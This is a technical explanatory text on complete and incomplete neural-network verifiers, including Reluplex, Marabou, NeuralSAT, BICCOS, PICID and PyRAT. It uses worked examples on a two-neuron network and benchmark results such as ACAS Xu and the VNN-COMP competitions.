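Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps the equations true throughout, but some values may fall outside their permitted ranges, and it repairs these one at a time. A variable alone on the left of an equation can't be changed by itself, so simplex rewrites the equations to swap it with a variable on the right that still has room to move. This swap is called a pivot. Simplex then shifts the out-of-range variable into range, which may push another out of range and require another repair. If a variable is out of range and no variable on the right of its equation has room to move in the direction needed, the constraints contradict each other.

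Reluplex allows the same kind of temporary error in the ReLUs by treating a neuron's input z and output a as separate variables that can violate a = max(0, z) during the search. Once every variable is in range, it picks a pair that violates this equation and changes one of the two values to satisfy it. If this pushes a variable out of range, it repeats the simplex repairs before fixing another pair. When every variable is in range and every pair satisfies the equation, the current values are a counterexample.

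Some pairs break again after they are repaired. Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits the pair only when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. This is called lazy splitting. It also ensures that the search ends, because every pair eventually either stays repaired or is split.

In the example it helps to add the triangle relaxation, although Reluplex itself started with only a ≥ 0. The search can then begin at the relaxation's lowest point, x = (1, −1), where the margin is −0.5. Neuron 1 is in order there, with z1 and a1 both 0, but neuron 2 has z2 = 1 and a2 = 2. There are two ways to repair it:

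- Lower a2 to 1. The margin rises to 0.5, which violates m ≤ 0.
- Raise z2 to 2. Since x1 is already at its maximum, x2 has to rise to 0. That lifts z1 to 1, and a1 with it, so the margin is again 0.5.

Either way, simplex has to push a2 above its true value to bring the margin back down to 0, which breaks neuron 2 again. The true margin is never below 0.5, and overstating a1 only raises it, so any relaxed solution with m ≤ 0 must overstate a2 by at least 0.5. Neuron 2 keeps failing because its relaxation allows m ≤ 0, and these repeated failures lead the solver to it without a branching heuristic.

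Now it splits on neuron 2. Suppose z2 ≤ 0. Then a2 is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5, a contradiction. The solver backtracks, which means that it withdraws the assumption z2 ≤ 0 along with every bound it derived from it, and tries z2 ≥ 0 instead. Now a2 equals z2, and since a1 ≥ z1,

m ≥ 1.5 + z1 − z2 = 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5.

This is also a contradiction, and no cases remain, so the answer is unsat. The solver arrived at the better of the two splitting orders by postponing the split.

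A solver can backtrack more than one split at a time. If it is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once. Reluplex does this but, unlike NeuralSAT, it doesn't record the failed combination of splits as a rule for the rest of the search.

### Bounds that start from the property

Reluplex can in fact finish the example without splitting at all, because the negated property is itself a constraint, and bounds can travel backwards from it:

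1. m ≤ 0 and a1 ≥ 0 force a2 to be at least 1.5.
2. An output above 0 means that neuron 2 is active, so z2 is also at least 1.5.
3. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives z1 = z2 − x1, which is at least 0.5. So neuron 1 is active as well.
4. With both neurons active, m = 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5 and contradicts m ≤ 0.

Forward interval arithmetic misses this because it never uses the property. Reluplex tightens bounds this way after every pivot, using the current form of the equations, and does so more thoroughly every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening settled the rest.

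### The collision-avoidance study

The study that made Reluplex known used the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers each. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. The five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

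| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advice is never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
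| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: advice is never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3 hours |
| Six further properties, one network each | 6 | 4 proved, 1 counterexample, 1 timed out | 100 hours |

The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The single counterexample in the last row was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Its developers planned to retrain it.

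Lazy splitting worked as intended. Even in the deepest search, the solver nested only 69 splits for a network with 300 ReLUs. But solving time rose steeply with the size of the input region. At one test point on one network, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a box with ε = 0.01 and four hours for ε = 0.1.

The same networks and properties are still in use. In the 2026 competition they make up a benchmark of 186 instances, and Ladner and colleagues give the limit as 116 seconds each, or six hours in total. Reluplex took about ten days on the instances it solved in 2017. The competition's extended track also has two new sets of 50 instances each on ACAS Xu networks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example available since MATLAB release R2026a, checks the properties with α,β-CROWN, which is not descended from Reluplex.

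### Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex, with its own simplex engine and little support for analysing the network as a whole. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that no longer uses Reluplex as its default procedure.

Marabou now does much of its work before the search. It passes bounds back and forth through all the constraints and replaces any ReLU it finds to be stable with a linear constraint. A separate component reconstructs the network's layers from the constraints and can run seven kinds of bound analysis on them, with CROWN's backward substitution as the default. Marabou repeats this analysis at every new search state and gives the tighter bounds to the solver, so it already combines logical search with the bounding method of α,β-CROWN.

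DeepSoI, the procedure that replaced Reluplex, adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being correct and tries to bring that total down to zero within the relaxation, instead of repairing pairs one by one. If the total reaches zero, DeepSoI has found a counterexample. In the two-neuron example, the total can't fall below 0.5, all of it from neuron 2. DeepSoI then splits on the ReLU with the largest influence on the total. Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure.

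Marabou also reduces the computation needed for each split. At the start, it adds an auxiliary variable s = a − z, which is never negative, to each ReLU. It can then make the neuron active by setting the upper limit of s to 0, or inactive by setting the upper limit of a to 0. Neither change adds an equation, so simplex can continue from where it was. This more than halved the running time of the simplex engine.

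To run in parallel, Marabou divides a query into independent parts and divides them again as processors become free. By default, it splits the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs, and splits on neurons otherwise. Alternatively, several processors can work on the same query with different random seeds. Marabou also handles more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, up from two (ReLU and maximum) in the first version. For sigmoid and tanh, it adds linear constraints step by step to rule out false counterexamples.

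Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 instances from four applications, using one processor core. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. In the 2023 competition, Marabou came second overall and first among the tools that ran only on CPUs.

### Why image networks are hard for it

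Marabou's strengths matter less as networks grow. At each search state it has to solve optimisation problems with variables and constraints for every neuron. Katz and colleagues noted that a large network can take millions of pivots, and each pivot starts from the equations left by the previous one, so the work doesn't divide into the large batches of matrix multiplications that suit a GPU. Branch and bound with a linear-programming solver had the same limitation when Wang and colleagues compared it with β-CROWN.

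The competition's image classifiers are far larger than the original test case, ACAS Xu. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, and the largest image network in the set has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Dividing up the input ranges is hopeless at that size, so the remaining option is to split on neurons, and a large network can have a great many unstable ones. Adding unstable neurons can make a property harder to verify even when the network's function stays exactly the same. Relusplitter, a 2026 benchmark, is meant to do this by rewriting existing networks, including ACAS Xu, to turn stable neurons into unstable ones.

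Work on the problem continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on the Reluplex algorithm.

### What its defenders can say

One argument for the SMT approach is that the solver reasons about the exact network. The relaxation guides the search, but the solver keeps each ReLU constraint until it has satisfied it or split it into cases, so a finished search answers the original question. Reluplex's arithmetic, however, was inexact. SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues found at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used floating-point numbers instead. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Marabou can now attach a checkable certificate to an unsat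 answer. β-CROWN is also complete, so exactness in this sense no longer distinguishes the SMT approach.

The range of questions Marabou can handle is a better argument. A query can put linear constraints on any variables, including hidden neurons, and can contain several networks or several copies of one. Wu and colleagues describe a robot navigation study that used such a query to look for endless loops. The query contained k copies of the controller, each connected to the next by the robot's movement, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in controllers for which gradient-based searches had found none, and researchers later observed such loops in a real robot. Another study used Marabou to check Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs, for whether users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. This was possible for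 some of the job profiles tested, but not for most.

Marabou also works as a component of larger programs. Some use it to find a set of input features that provably determines a network's output, and others use it to remove neurons while keeping the output within a set error. Vehicle, a language for connecting neural networks to general theorem provers, uses Marabou as its default verifier because its queries are more flexible than those of more specialised tools. Many such uses involve small networks, where the speed of a GPU matters little. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025), for example, used Marabou on networks with one layer of ten neurons and always got a definite answer.

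However, its lead in expressiveness is shrinking. The competition's 2026 specification format can describe properties that involve several networks, or several applications of the same network, which the old format could not. Ladner and colleagues report that the entrants handled most of the benchmarks written in the new format.

### Marabou's developers in 2025 and 2026

Marabou is not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, although its team supplied one of the benchmarks. We can't infer from its absence how it would have scored. Its developers have been working on proofs, among other things. Isac, Katz and Wu, who all worked on Marabou 2.0, co-wrote *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

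Another is speed. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a new implementation of α-CROWN, the version of bound propagation with tuned slopes. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the α-CROWN implementation in auto_LiRPA, a Python library that is awkward to call from other languages. Luna is written in C++, like Marabou's core, so a C++ verifier can link to it directly.

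Luna also changes the tuning by keeping the tightest range found so far for each hidden neuron. Otherwise, gradient ascent on the final bound can loosen these ranges, which makes more neurons unstable and the later relaxations worse. Luna still computes the gradient as if it had used the newly computed range.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 main benchmarks of the 2025 competition. On CPUs, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. Within 300 seconds, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 instances, whether or not they settled the property, against 1,887 for auto_LiRPA.

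Luna was also faster on average on every benchmark, but for small networks most of the gain comes from a faster start. On ACAS Xu, Luna took 1.4 seconds, including 0.5 to start, while auto_LiRPA took 6.2, including 4.8 to start. A faster start helps a program that launches the verifier repeatedly, but hardly matters in one long search. Luna saved more time on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where it took 45 seconds on CPUs compared with 137 for auto_LiRPA, and 13 seconds on a GPU compared with 25.

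In these tests, the GPU helped on CIFAR-100 but not on ACAS Xu. Luna's average time on ACAS Xu rose from 1.4 seconds on CPUs to 3.9 on the GPU machine. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 45 seconds to 13, even though the CPU average leaves out the larger of the two classifiers, on which auto_LiRPA timed out.

Luna can't yet handle the operations that transformers need. It is also an incomplete verifier, because by itself it never splits. LeCates and Wu say that work to integrate it into a complete verifier such as Marabou is ongoing. Until that is done, the timings measure how quickly Luna computes bounds, not how many more properties Marabou could prove with it.

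## NeuralSAT: learning from cases already ruled out

Reluplex keeps no record of the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out, so it may have to rule out the same one again. SAT solvers, which solve problems in true-or-false logic, have avoided this repetition since the 1990s by turning each contradiction into a new rule. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which does the same for neural networks, in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that Reluplex gave up this benefit by splitting cases inside its arithmetic solver, where the logical search could not learn from them.

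### The search loop

NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T), which combines DPLL, a 1961 search method for SAT problems, with a second solver that handles a theory, T. NeuralSAT creates a variable for each ReLU that is true if the neuron is active and false otherwise. It then looks for a combination of neuron states under which some input in the box violates the property.

The solver's rules are clauses, which have the form "neuron 3 is active or neuron 8 is inactive or …". At least one part of every clause has to be true. The search repeats these steps:

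1. Propagate. If all parts of a clause but one are false, the last part must be true, so the solver sets that neuron's state. This may force further states through other clauses.
2. Check. The theory solver tests whether a violation is still possible with the states set so far.
3. Decide. If it is, the solver picks an undecided neuron and gives it a random state. It picks the neuron with filtered smart branching, the heuristic that β-CROWN also uses. Each decision starts a new level.
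4. Analyse. If a violation is impossible, or if two clauses force opposite states, there is a conflict. The solver traces it back to the decisions that caused it and adds a clause that forbids them in combination.
5. Jump back. The solver withdraws every decision made after the second most recent level in the new clause. If the clause has only one part, it withdraws all of them.
6. Restart. After 300 cases or 50 seconds, the solver drops all its decisions, keeps the clauses and begins again with a different order of splits.

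NeuralSAT returns unsat when it reaches a conflict and has no decision left to undo. It returns sat if every neuron has a state and the theory solver still finds a solution.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the analysis with five neurons. The solver has made neuron 5 inactive at level 3 and neuron 1 active at level 6. Its clauses give four rules: if 1 is active, so is 2; if 2 is active, so is 4; if 1 is active and 5 is inactive, then 3 is active; and 3 and 4 can't both be active. The first three rules force 3 and 4 to be active, which conflicts with the fourth. The solver works back through the rules, replacing each forced state with the states that forced it, until only "1 active" and "5 inactive" remain. The new clause is "1 is inactive or 5 is active". The conflict didn't depend on the decisions at levels 4 and 5, so the solver jumps back to level 3, where the new clause immediately makes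 neuron 1 inactive.

### What the theory solver computes

In the 2023 version, the theory solver combines linear programming with bound propagation. It first gives Gurobi a linear program that contains the input box, the negated property and the linear expression for every neuron with a known state. The program leaves out the ReLU constraints of undecided neurons. If it has no solution, neither does the full problem, so there is a conflict.

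If the program has a solution but some neurons are still undecided, the solver uses linear programming to shrink the input ranges and then computes bounds for the hidden neurons and outputs. These bounds may rule out a violation. They may also show that an undecided neuron is now stable, in which case the solver sets its state without a decision. SMT researchers usually advise against checking every undecided variable for this at each step, but Duong and colleagues found that doing so added only about 4% to the running time on average.

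NeuralSAT gets its bounds from LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN also uses and that runs on a GPU for large networks. It also tries adversarial attacks before starting a proof and splits the input ranges of small problems, as α,β-CROWN does. It mainly adds the record of conflicts and the restarts. Comparing the two tools therefore partly tests whether the record is worth keeping, although they also differ in their use of linear programming and in many settings.

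### The two-neuron network from a poor first choice

In the two-neuron example, with nothing decided, the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which doesn't rule out a violation. Suppose the solver decides that neuron 1 is active. The bound stays at −0.5, so the solver also decides that neuron 2 is inactive. Now a2 is 0 and the margin is 1.5 + z1, which is at least 1.5 and contradicts the negated property m ≤ 0.

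The simplest clause forbids both decisions together: "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active". Tracing forced states doesn't shorten it, because the solver chose both states itself. The search then continues as follows:

- With neuron 1 still active, the clause forces neuron 2 to be active. The margin is 1.5 − x1, at least 0.5, so this is another conflict.
- Neuron 1 can't be active with neuron 2 in either state, so it must be inactive. That already makes the clause true, and it forces nothing further.
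- Plain bound propagation gives −1.5 here, so the solver has to decide neuron 2 again and refute both of its states.

That makes four leaves, as many as plain branch and bound needs with the same first split.

Analysing the first conflict more closely gives a better clause. The margin is 1.5 + a1 − a2. Since a1 is never negative and a2 is 0, the margin is at least 1.5 whatever state neuron 1 is in. Only the decision about neuron 2 caused the conflict, so the clause is "neuron 2 is active". Because the clause has a single part, the solver withdraws both decisions and starts again with neuron 2 active. The bound is now 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5, so there is another conflict. With no decision left to withdraw, the solver returns unsat after two leaves.

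Filtered smart branching would have chosen neuron 2 first and needed only two leaves anyway. Clause learning helps when the heuristic chooses badly, so it helps less as the heuristic improves.

The longer clause fails because any two leaves of a search tree differ in at least one decision. A clause that lists all the decisions leading to one leaf is therefore already true at every other leaf, and can't rule any of them out. A recorded conflict is useful only if the solver shortens it, or if a different search passes through the same combination of states. A restart begins such a search by splitting the neurons in a different order.

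### The first evaluation

In 2023 Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on four benchmarks from the 2022 competition: the collision-avoidance networks, fully connected digit classifiers and two sets of CIFAR-10 classifiers. They added a fifth benchmark because many competition problems take only a few seconds. They varied the architecture of one CIFAR-10 network to produce 42 networks, then removed the problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. That left 60 hard problems, all of them robust.

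MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier whose relaxations link several neurons. The comparison also included nnenum, which combines several kinds of abstract shape, and the 2021 and 2022 versions of Marabou. The time limit was 30 minutes for the hard instances and 15 for the others.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Proved among the 60 hard instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 452 | 133 | 60 |
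| NeuralSAT | 411 | 136 | 58 |
| MN-BaB | 367 | 116 | 47 |
| nnenum | 228 | 78 | did not run |
| Marabou (2021) | 173 | 66 | did not run |
| Marabou (2022) | 126 | 63 | did not run |

NeuralSAT did worst on the fully connected digit classifiers, where it proved 34 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 56. nnenum and the 2021 version of Marabou also beat it there and on the collision-avoidance networks. NeuralSAT's advantage over Marabou came from the large networks, none of which Marabou could handle.

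The comparison with Marabou can't separate the effect of clause learning from that of the bounds, because NeuralSAT also used LiRPA's bounds and a GPU. Duong and colleagues take NeuralSAT's advantage over Marabou as evidence for clause learning, but α,β-CROWN did better on the large networks without recording any conflicts.

An ablation test measured the effect of restarts by removing them. With up to three restarts per problem, NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 hard instances, 53% more than the 38 it proved without them. The median number of decisions was 9% lower with restarts.

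However, this experiment removed only the restarts and left clause learning on in both runs. A restart both changes the order of splits and carries recorded clauses into a new search, and either could explain the 20 additional proofs. Duong and colleagues expect a restart without clauses to achieve little, because it amounts to running the verifier again with a different random seed. Testing this would require a third run in which the solver restarts but discards its clauses.

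### How much one clause can rule out

Duong and colleagues also argue that learning should become more valuable as networks grow. In a network with n neurons, a clause with c parts rules out 2^(n−c) combinations of neuron states. On their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the clauses had 16 parts on average, and a clause of that length rules out 2^62,448 combinations.

That number is enormous, but the total is 2^62,464, so each clause rules out one in every 2^16, or 65,536, combinations. This share depends only on the length of the clause, not on the size of the network, and each additional part halves it. In the two-neuron example, the clause with two parts rules out a quarter of the combinations, which is the one leaf the solver has already refuted, and the clause with one part rules out half.

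Propagation can use a 16-part clause, which is short compared with 62,464 neurons, only after the search has made 15 of the parts false. That may happen rarely. The value of learning on large networks therefore depends on whether conflicts there have short explanations and whether finding them saves more time than it takes.

### Shortening conflicts on large image networks

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in branch and bound. It presents BICCOS, the α,β-CROWN component that derives cutting planes from refuted cases, and reports that conflicts taken directly from the search tree don't help in the rest of that tree, for the reason given above.

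BICCOS shortens them by trial and error. Each split in a refuted case has a multiplier, like β in β-CROWN, and a multiplier of zero suggests that the split wasn't needed for the bound. Among the splits with zero multipliers, the program drops those that raised the bound least when the search introduced them, then recomputes the bound. If the case is still refuted, the shorter list is a valid conflict, and the program tries to shorten it further.

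BICCOS also uses a conflict differently from a SAT solver. Let p1 and p2 be 1 if neurons 1 and 2 are active and 0 if they are inactive. The weak clause from the example then becomes

p1 − p2 ≤ 0,

which excludes p1 = 1 together with p2 = 0. In the relaxation, p1 and p2 can take any value between 0 and 1, so this inequality can tighten the bounds before the search has decided either neuron. A clause in a SAT solver has no effect until all but one of its parts are false. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main advantage of their cuts over clause learning, and add that conflicts learned by a SAT-style solver could be translated into cuts as well.

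BICCOS starts by growing several shallow trees with different splits and sharing the cuts among them, to collect conflicts that apply beyond one tree. It then keeps the most promising tree and explores its shallow cases first, since they involve fewer decisions.

BICCOS brought a modest gain on large image networks. On the competition's CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN verified 119 of 200 instances with β-CROWN alone and 125 with BICCOS. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the number rose from 135 to 140. Attacks had shown that at most 168 of the CIFAR-100 instances and 157 of the Tiny ImageNet instances could be robust. The gain was larger on one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, where the basic version of BICCOS raised the share of verified images from 47.5% to 52.0%, with an upper limit of 65%.

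So conflicts on large image networks can have explanations short enough to be useful. But even after shortening them, BICCOS resolved only 6 of the 49 open instances on CIFAR-100 and 5 of the 22 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Reading the clause from a proof

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) criticise NeuralSAT and similar verifiers for either learning naive clauses or calling the solver again to shorten them. Their tool, also called PICID, finds short clauses without these repeated calls. It uses Marabou as the theory solver and CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, for the logical search.

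When a linear program has no solution, the solver can supply a proof in the form of a weighted sum of the equations. The equations force this sum to be zero, but the limits on the variables keep it below zero, which is a contradiction. Only some of the limits appear in the calculation, and PICID traces where each of them came from:

- A limit from the original problem adds nothing to the clause.
- A limit that follows directly from a decision adds that decision.
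- If the solver derived a limit along the way, PICID examines the proof of that limit in the same manner.

In the two-neuron example, the proof of the first conflict needs the lower limit of a1, the upper limit of a2 and the negated property m ≤ 0. The lower limit is 0 for every ReLU, and the negated property belongs to the original problem. Only the upper limit of a2 came from a decision (that neuron 2 is inactive), so PICID would learn the one-part clause immediately. PICID also shortens clauses by removing any derived limits the proof doesn't need before it follows the rest.

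Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Both ran on one processor core, with a limit of 90 minutes for the collision-avoidance and digit problems and 30 minutes for the others. The times below are averages over the unsat problems that all the compared tools solved:

| Benchmark | Proved by Marabou | Proved by PICID | Marabou, average time | PICID, average time |
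|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 82 | 95 | 522 s | 226 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 7 | 8 | 174 s | 64 s |
| Text classifiers | 202 | 246 | 94 s | 19 s |
| Handwritten digits | 165 | 209 | 343 s | 75 s |

PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times as fast on these problems. Results were mixed when a counterexample existed. On the digit networks, PICID found 25 counterexamples and Marabou found 36, perhaps because recorded conflicts are more useful for excluding cases than for finding a violation. The SAT solver also chooses splits in its own way, so some of the speed-up may not come from the clauses.

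The largest network in this comparison had 1,024 neurons. PICID leaves out the symbolic bound propagation that gives NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN much of their speed, because its steps are harder to turn into detailed proofs. On the collision-avoidance networks, NeuralSAT proved 135 properties, while PICID proved 95 on one core and 110 on 16, so PICID's better clauses did not make up for its weaker bounds. A tool that combined better clauses with stronger bounds might outperform both, but Isac and colleagues list proofs for these bounding methods as future work.

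### Using conflicts again in related queries

A conflict can also be useful in a later query on the same network. For example, finding the largest ε at which a network is robust takes a series of queries with different values of ε. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflicts from earlier queries in later ones. It proves that this is sound if the later query uses the same network, its input set lies within the earlier one, and every output it counts as a violation was also a violation in the earlier query. This is because if no input in the larger set can produce both certain neuron states and a violation, no input in the smaller set can either.

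A conflict learned with a smaller ε may not hold for a larger one, as the two-neuron network shows. With ε = 1, a violation is impossible when neuron 2 is active. With ε = 2, the box includes the point x1 = 2, x2 = 0, where neuron 2 is active and the margin is 1.5 + 2 − 4 = −0.5. A solver that reused the old conflict on the larger box would miss this counterexample and could wrongly report that the network is robust. When searching for the largest safe ε, Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse conflicts only from queries with a larger ε than the current one.

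They added the method to Marabou, with CaDiCaL managing the clauses, and tested it on three tasks. The first was to find the largest safe ε on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The second was to answer 491 queries from training a stability certificate for a simulated spacecraft docking system. Whenever one of these queries ran out of time, Marabou halved the input region and reused the conflicts from the failed attempt on each half. The third was to find a small set of pixels that determines the network's answer for a traffic sign.

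| Task | Conflicts recorded | Times they ruled out a case or forced a state | Result without reuse | Result with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε | 107.4 | 8.2 | 316 s | 234 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 7.9 | 1.7 | 84 s | 44 s |
| Traffic signs | 92.1 | 2.3 | 849 pixels | 844 pixels |

Averaged per task, reuse made the docking queries 1.92 times as fast and the search for ε 1.35 times as fast. It also increased the number of images for which Marabou found the largest safe ε within the time limit from 160 to 185. The traffic-sign explanations hardly changed, and only 70 of the 1,000 images had produced any conflicts to reuse.

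The number of uses varies more between tasks than the speed-ups do. There was one use for about every five conflicts in the docking task, every 13 in the digit task and every 40 in the traffic-sign task. The docking system has only four input dimensions, while the traffic-sign task uses a convolutional image network. This fits the suspicion that conflicts on image networks are too specific to recur, but the three tasks also have different kinds of query, so the comparison is not controlled.

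The implementation also records conflicts without shortening them, so a clause may include decisions that did not contribute to the contradiction. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening them to future work. PICID's method of tracing proofs is an obvious candidate for this, since both tools build on Marabou.

### Learning in sequence, computing in batches

A GPU is fastest when it computes many cases at once, but a learned clause can only help with later cases, so cases computed together can't benefit from clauses learned from one another.

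In the two-neuron example, suppose the solver splits on neuron 1, examines both halves together, then splits each on neuron 2 and checks all four leaves in one batch. One leaf yields the clause "neuron 2 is active". That clause would have ruled out another leaf with neuron 2 inactive, but the GPU has already processed it. The batch therefore checks four leaves where a sequential search checks only two, though it may still take less time.

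NeuralSAT's developers extended it to search in parallel. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the extension, VeriStable, which follows both states of a neuron at the same time. The solver doesn't need to backtrack when one branch fails because it is already working on the other. The branches still share their learned clauses.

VeriStable also does more to find neurons that have become stable within a case. In a small example with four hidden neurons, bound propagation put one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9, and linear programming raised the lower limit to 0. This showed that the neuron was active throughout the case, so the solver never had to split it. Later versions make this check with a mixed-integer program. Duong and colleagues report that stability checks, parallel search and new restart rules together solved 12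 times as many problems as the original NeuralSAT.

*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) learns and manages clauses asynchronously, so the main search doesn't have to wait. Liu, Yang and colleagues say that applying the standard SAT procedure directly wasted time, and they report a significant speed-up in most cases on collision-avoidance and handwritten-digit networks. Neither benchmark includes the large image networks for which GPU batches matter most.

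### Running without tuning

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, make a different case for a later version of their tool, which is that it works without adjustment. They ran it with the same settings on 12 benchmarks from the 2024 competition, with a limit of 500 seconds per instance. The developers of α,β-CROWN supply a separate configuration for each benchmark, which changes ten parameters on average. Duong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN both with these configurations and with its default settings:

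| Tool | Instances solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned | 88.8% | 1,298 | 982 |
| NeuralSAT, new version | 88.7% | 1,296 | 981 |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 version | 84.7% | 1,201 | 973 |
| α,β-CROWN, default | 71.9% | 892 | 954 |

The last row matters for someone with a new network and no expert at hand. But of the 434 instances that α,β-CROWN lost without tuning, 357 came from three benchmarks: the collision-avoidance networks, networks used inside computer systems, and a set called Meta Room, where it solved none. It lost only 17 on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers combined.

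NeuralSAT avoids such failures partly by making some of the choices automatically. It selects a bounding method and decides whether to split inputs or neurons based on the network and the property. Its developers had access to the competition's benchmarks when they wrote the rules for these choices, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work on unfamiliar problems.

Most of the gains over the 2024 version came from two changes unrelated to clause learning. The first, for networks with many outputs, processes several output conditions at once, using looser bounds that need less memory. This raised the number of properties proved from 98 to 122 on CIFAR-100 and from 102 to 139 on Tiny ImageNet. The second tries a mixed-integer solver before the DPLL(T) search if the network has only small fully connected layers. This added 33 proofs on a benchmark of text classifiers.

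## PyRAT: abstract interpretation with zonotopes

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) treats the whole perturbation box as one geometric shape, passes it forward through the network layer by layer, and checks whether the final shape contains a violation. CEA, the French public research body for atomic and alternative energies, has been developing the tool since 2019. The method, abstract interpretation, is four decades older and comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs.

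### Running a program on sets of values

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. It lets an analyser prove facts about a program without running it on every input. The analyser keeps a description of all the values each variable might have and updates it using a rule for each instruction. If x lies between 0 and 10, then after x = x + 1 it lies between 1 and 11. If the final description rules out an error, no input can cause it.

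In 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, applied the theory to neural networks with ReLU and convolutional layers. The analyser needs an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes it can store and compute with, such as boxes or zonotopes. It also needs a transfer rule for every layer. If f is the layer and S is a shape, the rule returns a new shape f#(S), and it is sound if

f(x) lies in f#(S) for every point x in S.

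Each layer's output shape is the next layer's input shape. An input from the box lies in the first shape, its value after one layer lies in the second, and so on, so the last shape contains every output the network can produce on the box. It usually contains other points too, because the rules have to enlarge the exact result to a shape in the domain. If every point in the last shape has a positive margin, the network is robust. If some point doesn't, the analyser can't determine whether that point is a real output, so it returns "unknown".

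A neural network is in some ways easier to verify than a program. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that a network has no loops and allocates no memory, but has huge matrices.

Interval arithmetic is abstract interpretation with boxes. Gehr and colleagues compare boxes with other shapes by enclosing four points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, a zonotope contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. The tighter shapes take longer to compute.

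### Zonotopes: values with shared error terms

A zonotope describes every quantity in the network as a centre plus error terms:

value = c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + …

Each e varies independently between −1 and 1, and the same e can appear in many quantities. To find the range of one quantity, the verifier adds up the absolute values of its coefficients, then subtracts that sum from the centre to get the lower bound and adds it to the centre to get the upper bound.

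In the two-neuron example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = 2·e1 + e2. Their ranges are [−2, 2] and [−3, 3], the same as with intervals. But subtracting the two expressions also gives z2 − z1 = e1, which is at most 1, and intervals cannot express this relation.

### The ReLU rule, from AI2 to DeepZ

A ReLU bends the zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope. AI2 cut the zonotope at z = 0, set z to 0 in the negative part, and enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. Both cutting and enclosing can add points that the network never reaches. AI2 could also keep a set of up to 64 zonotopes instead of merging them into one.

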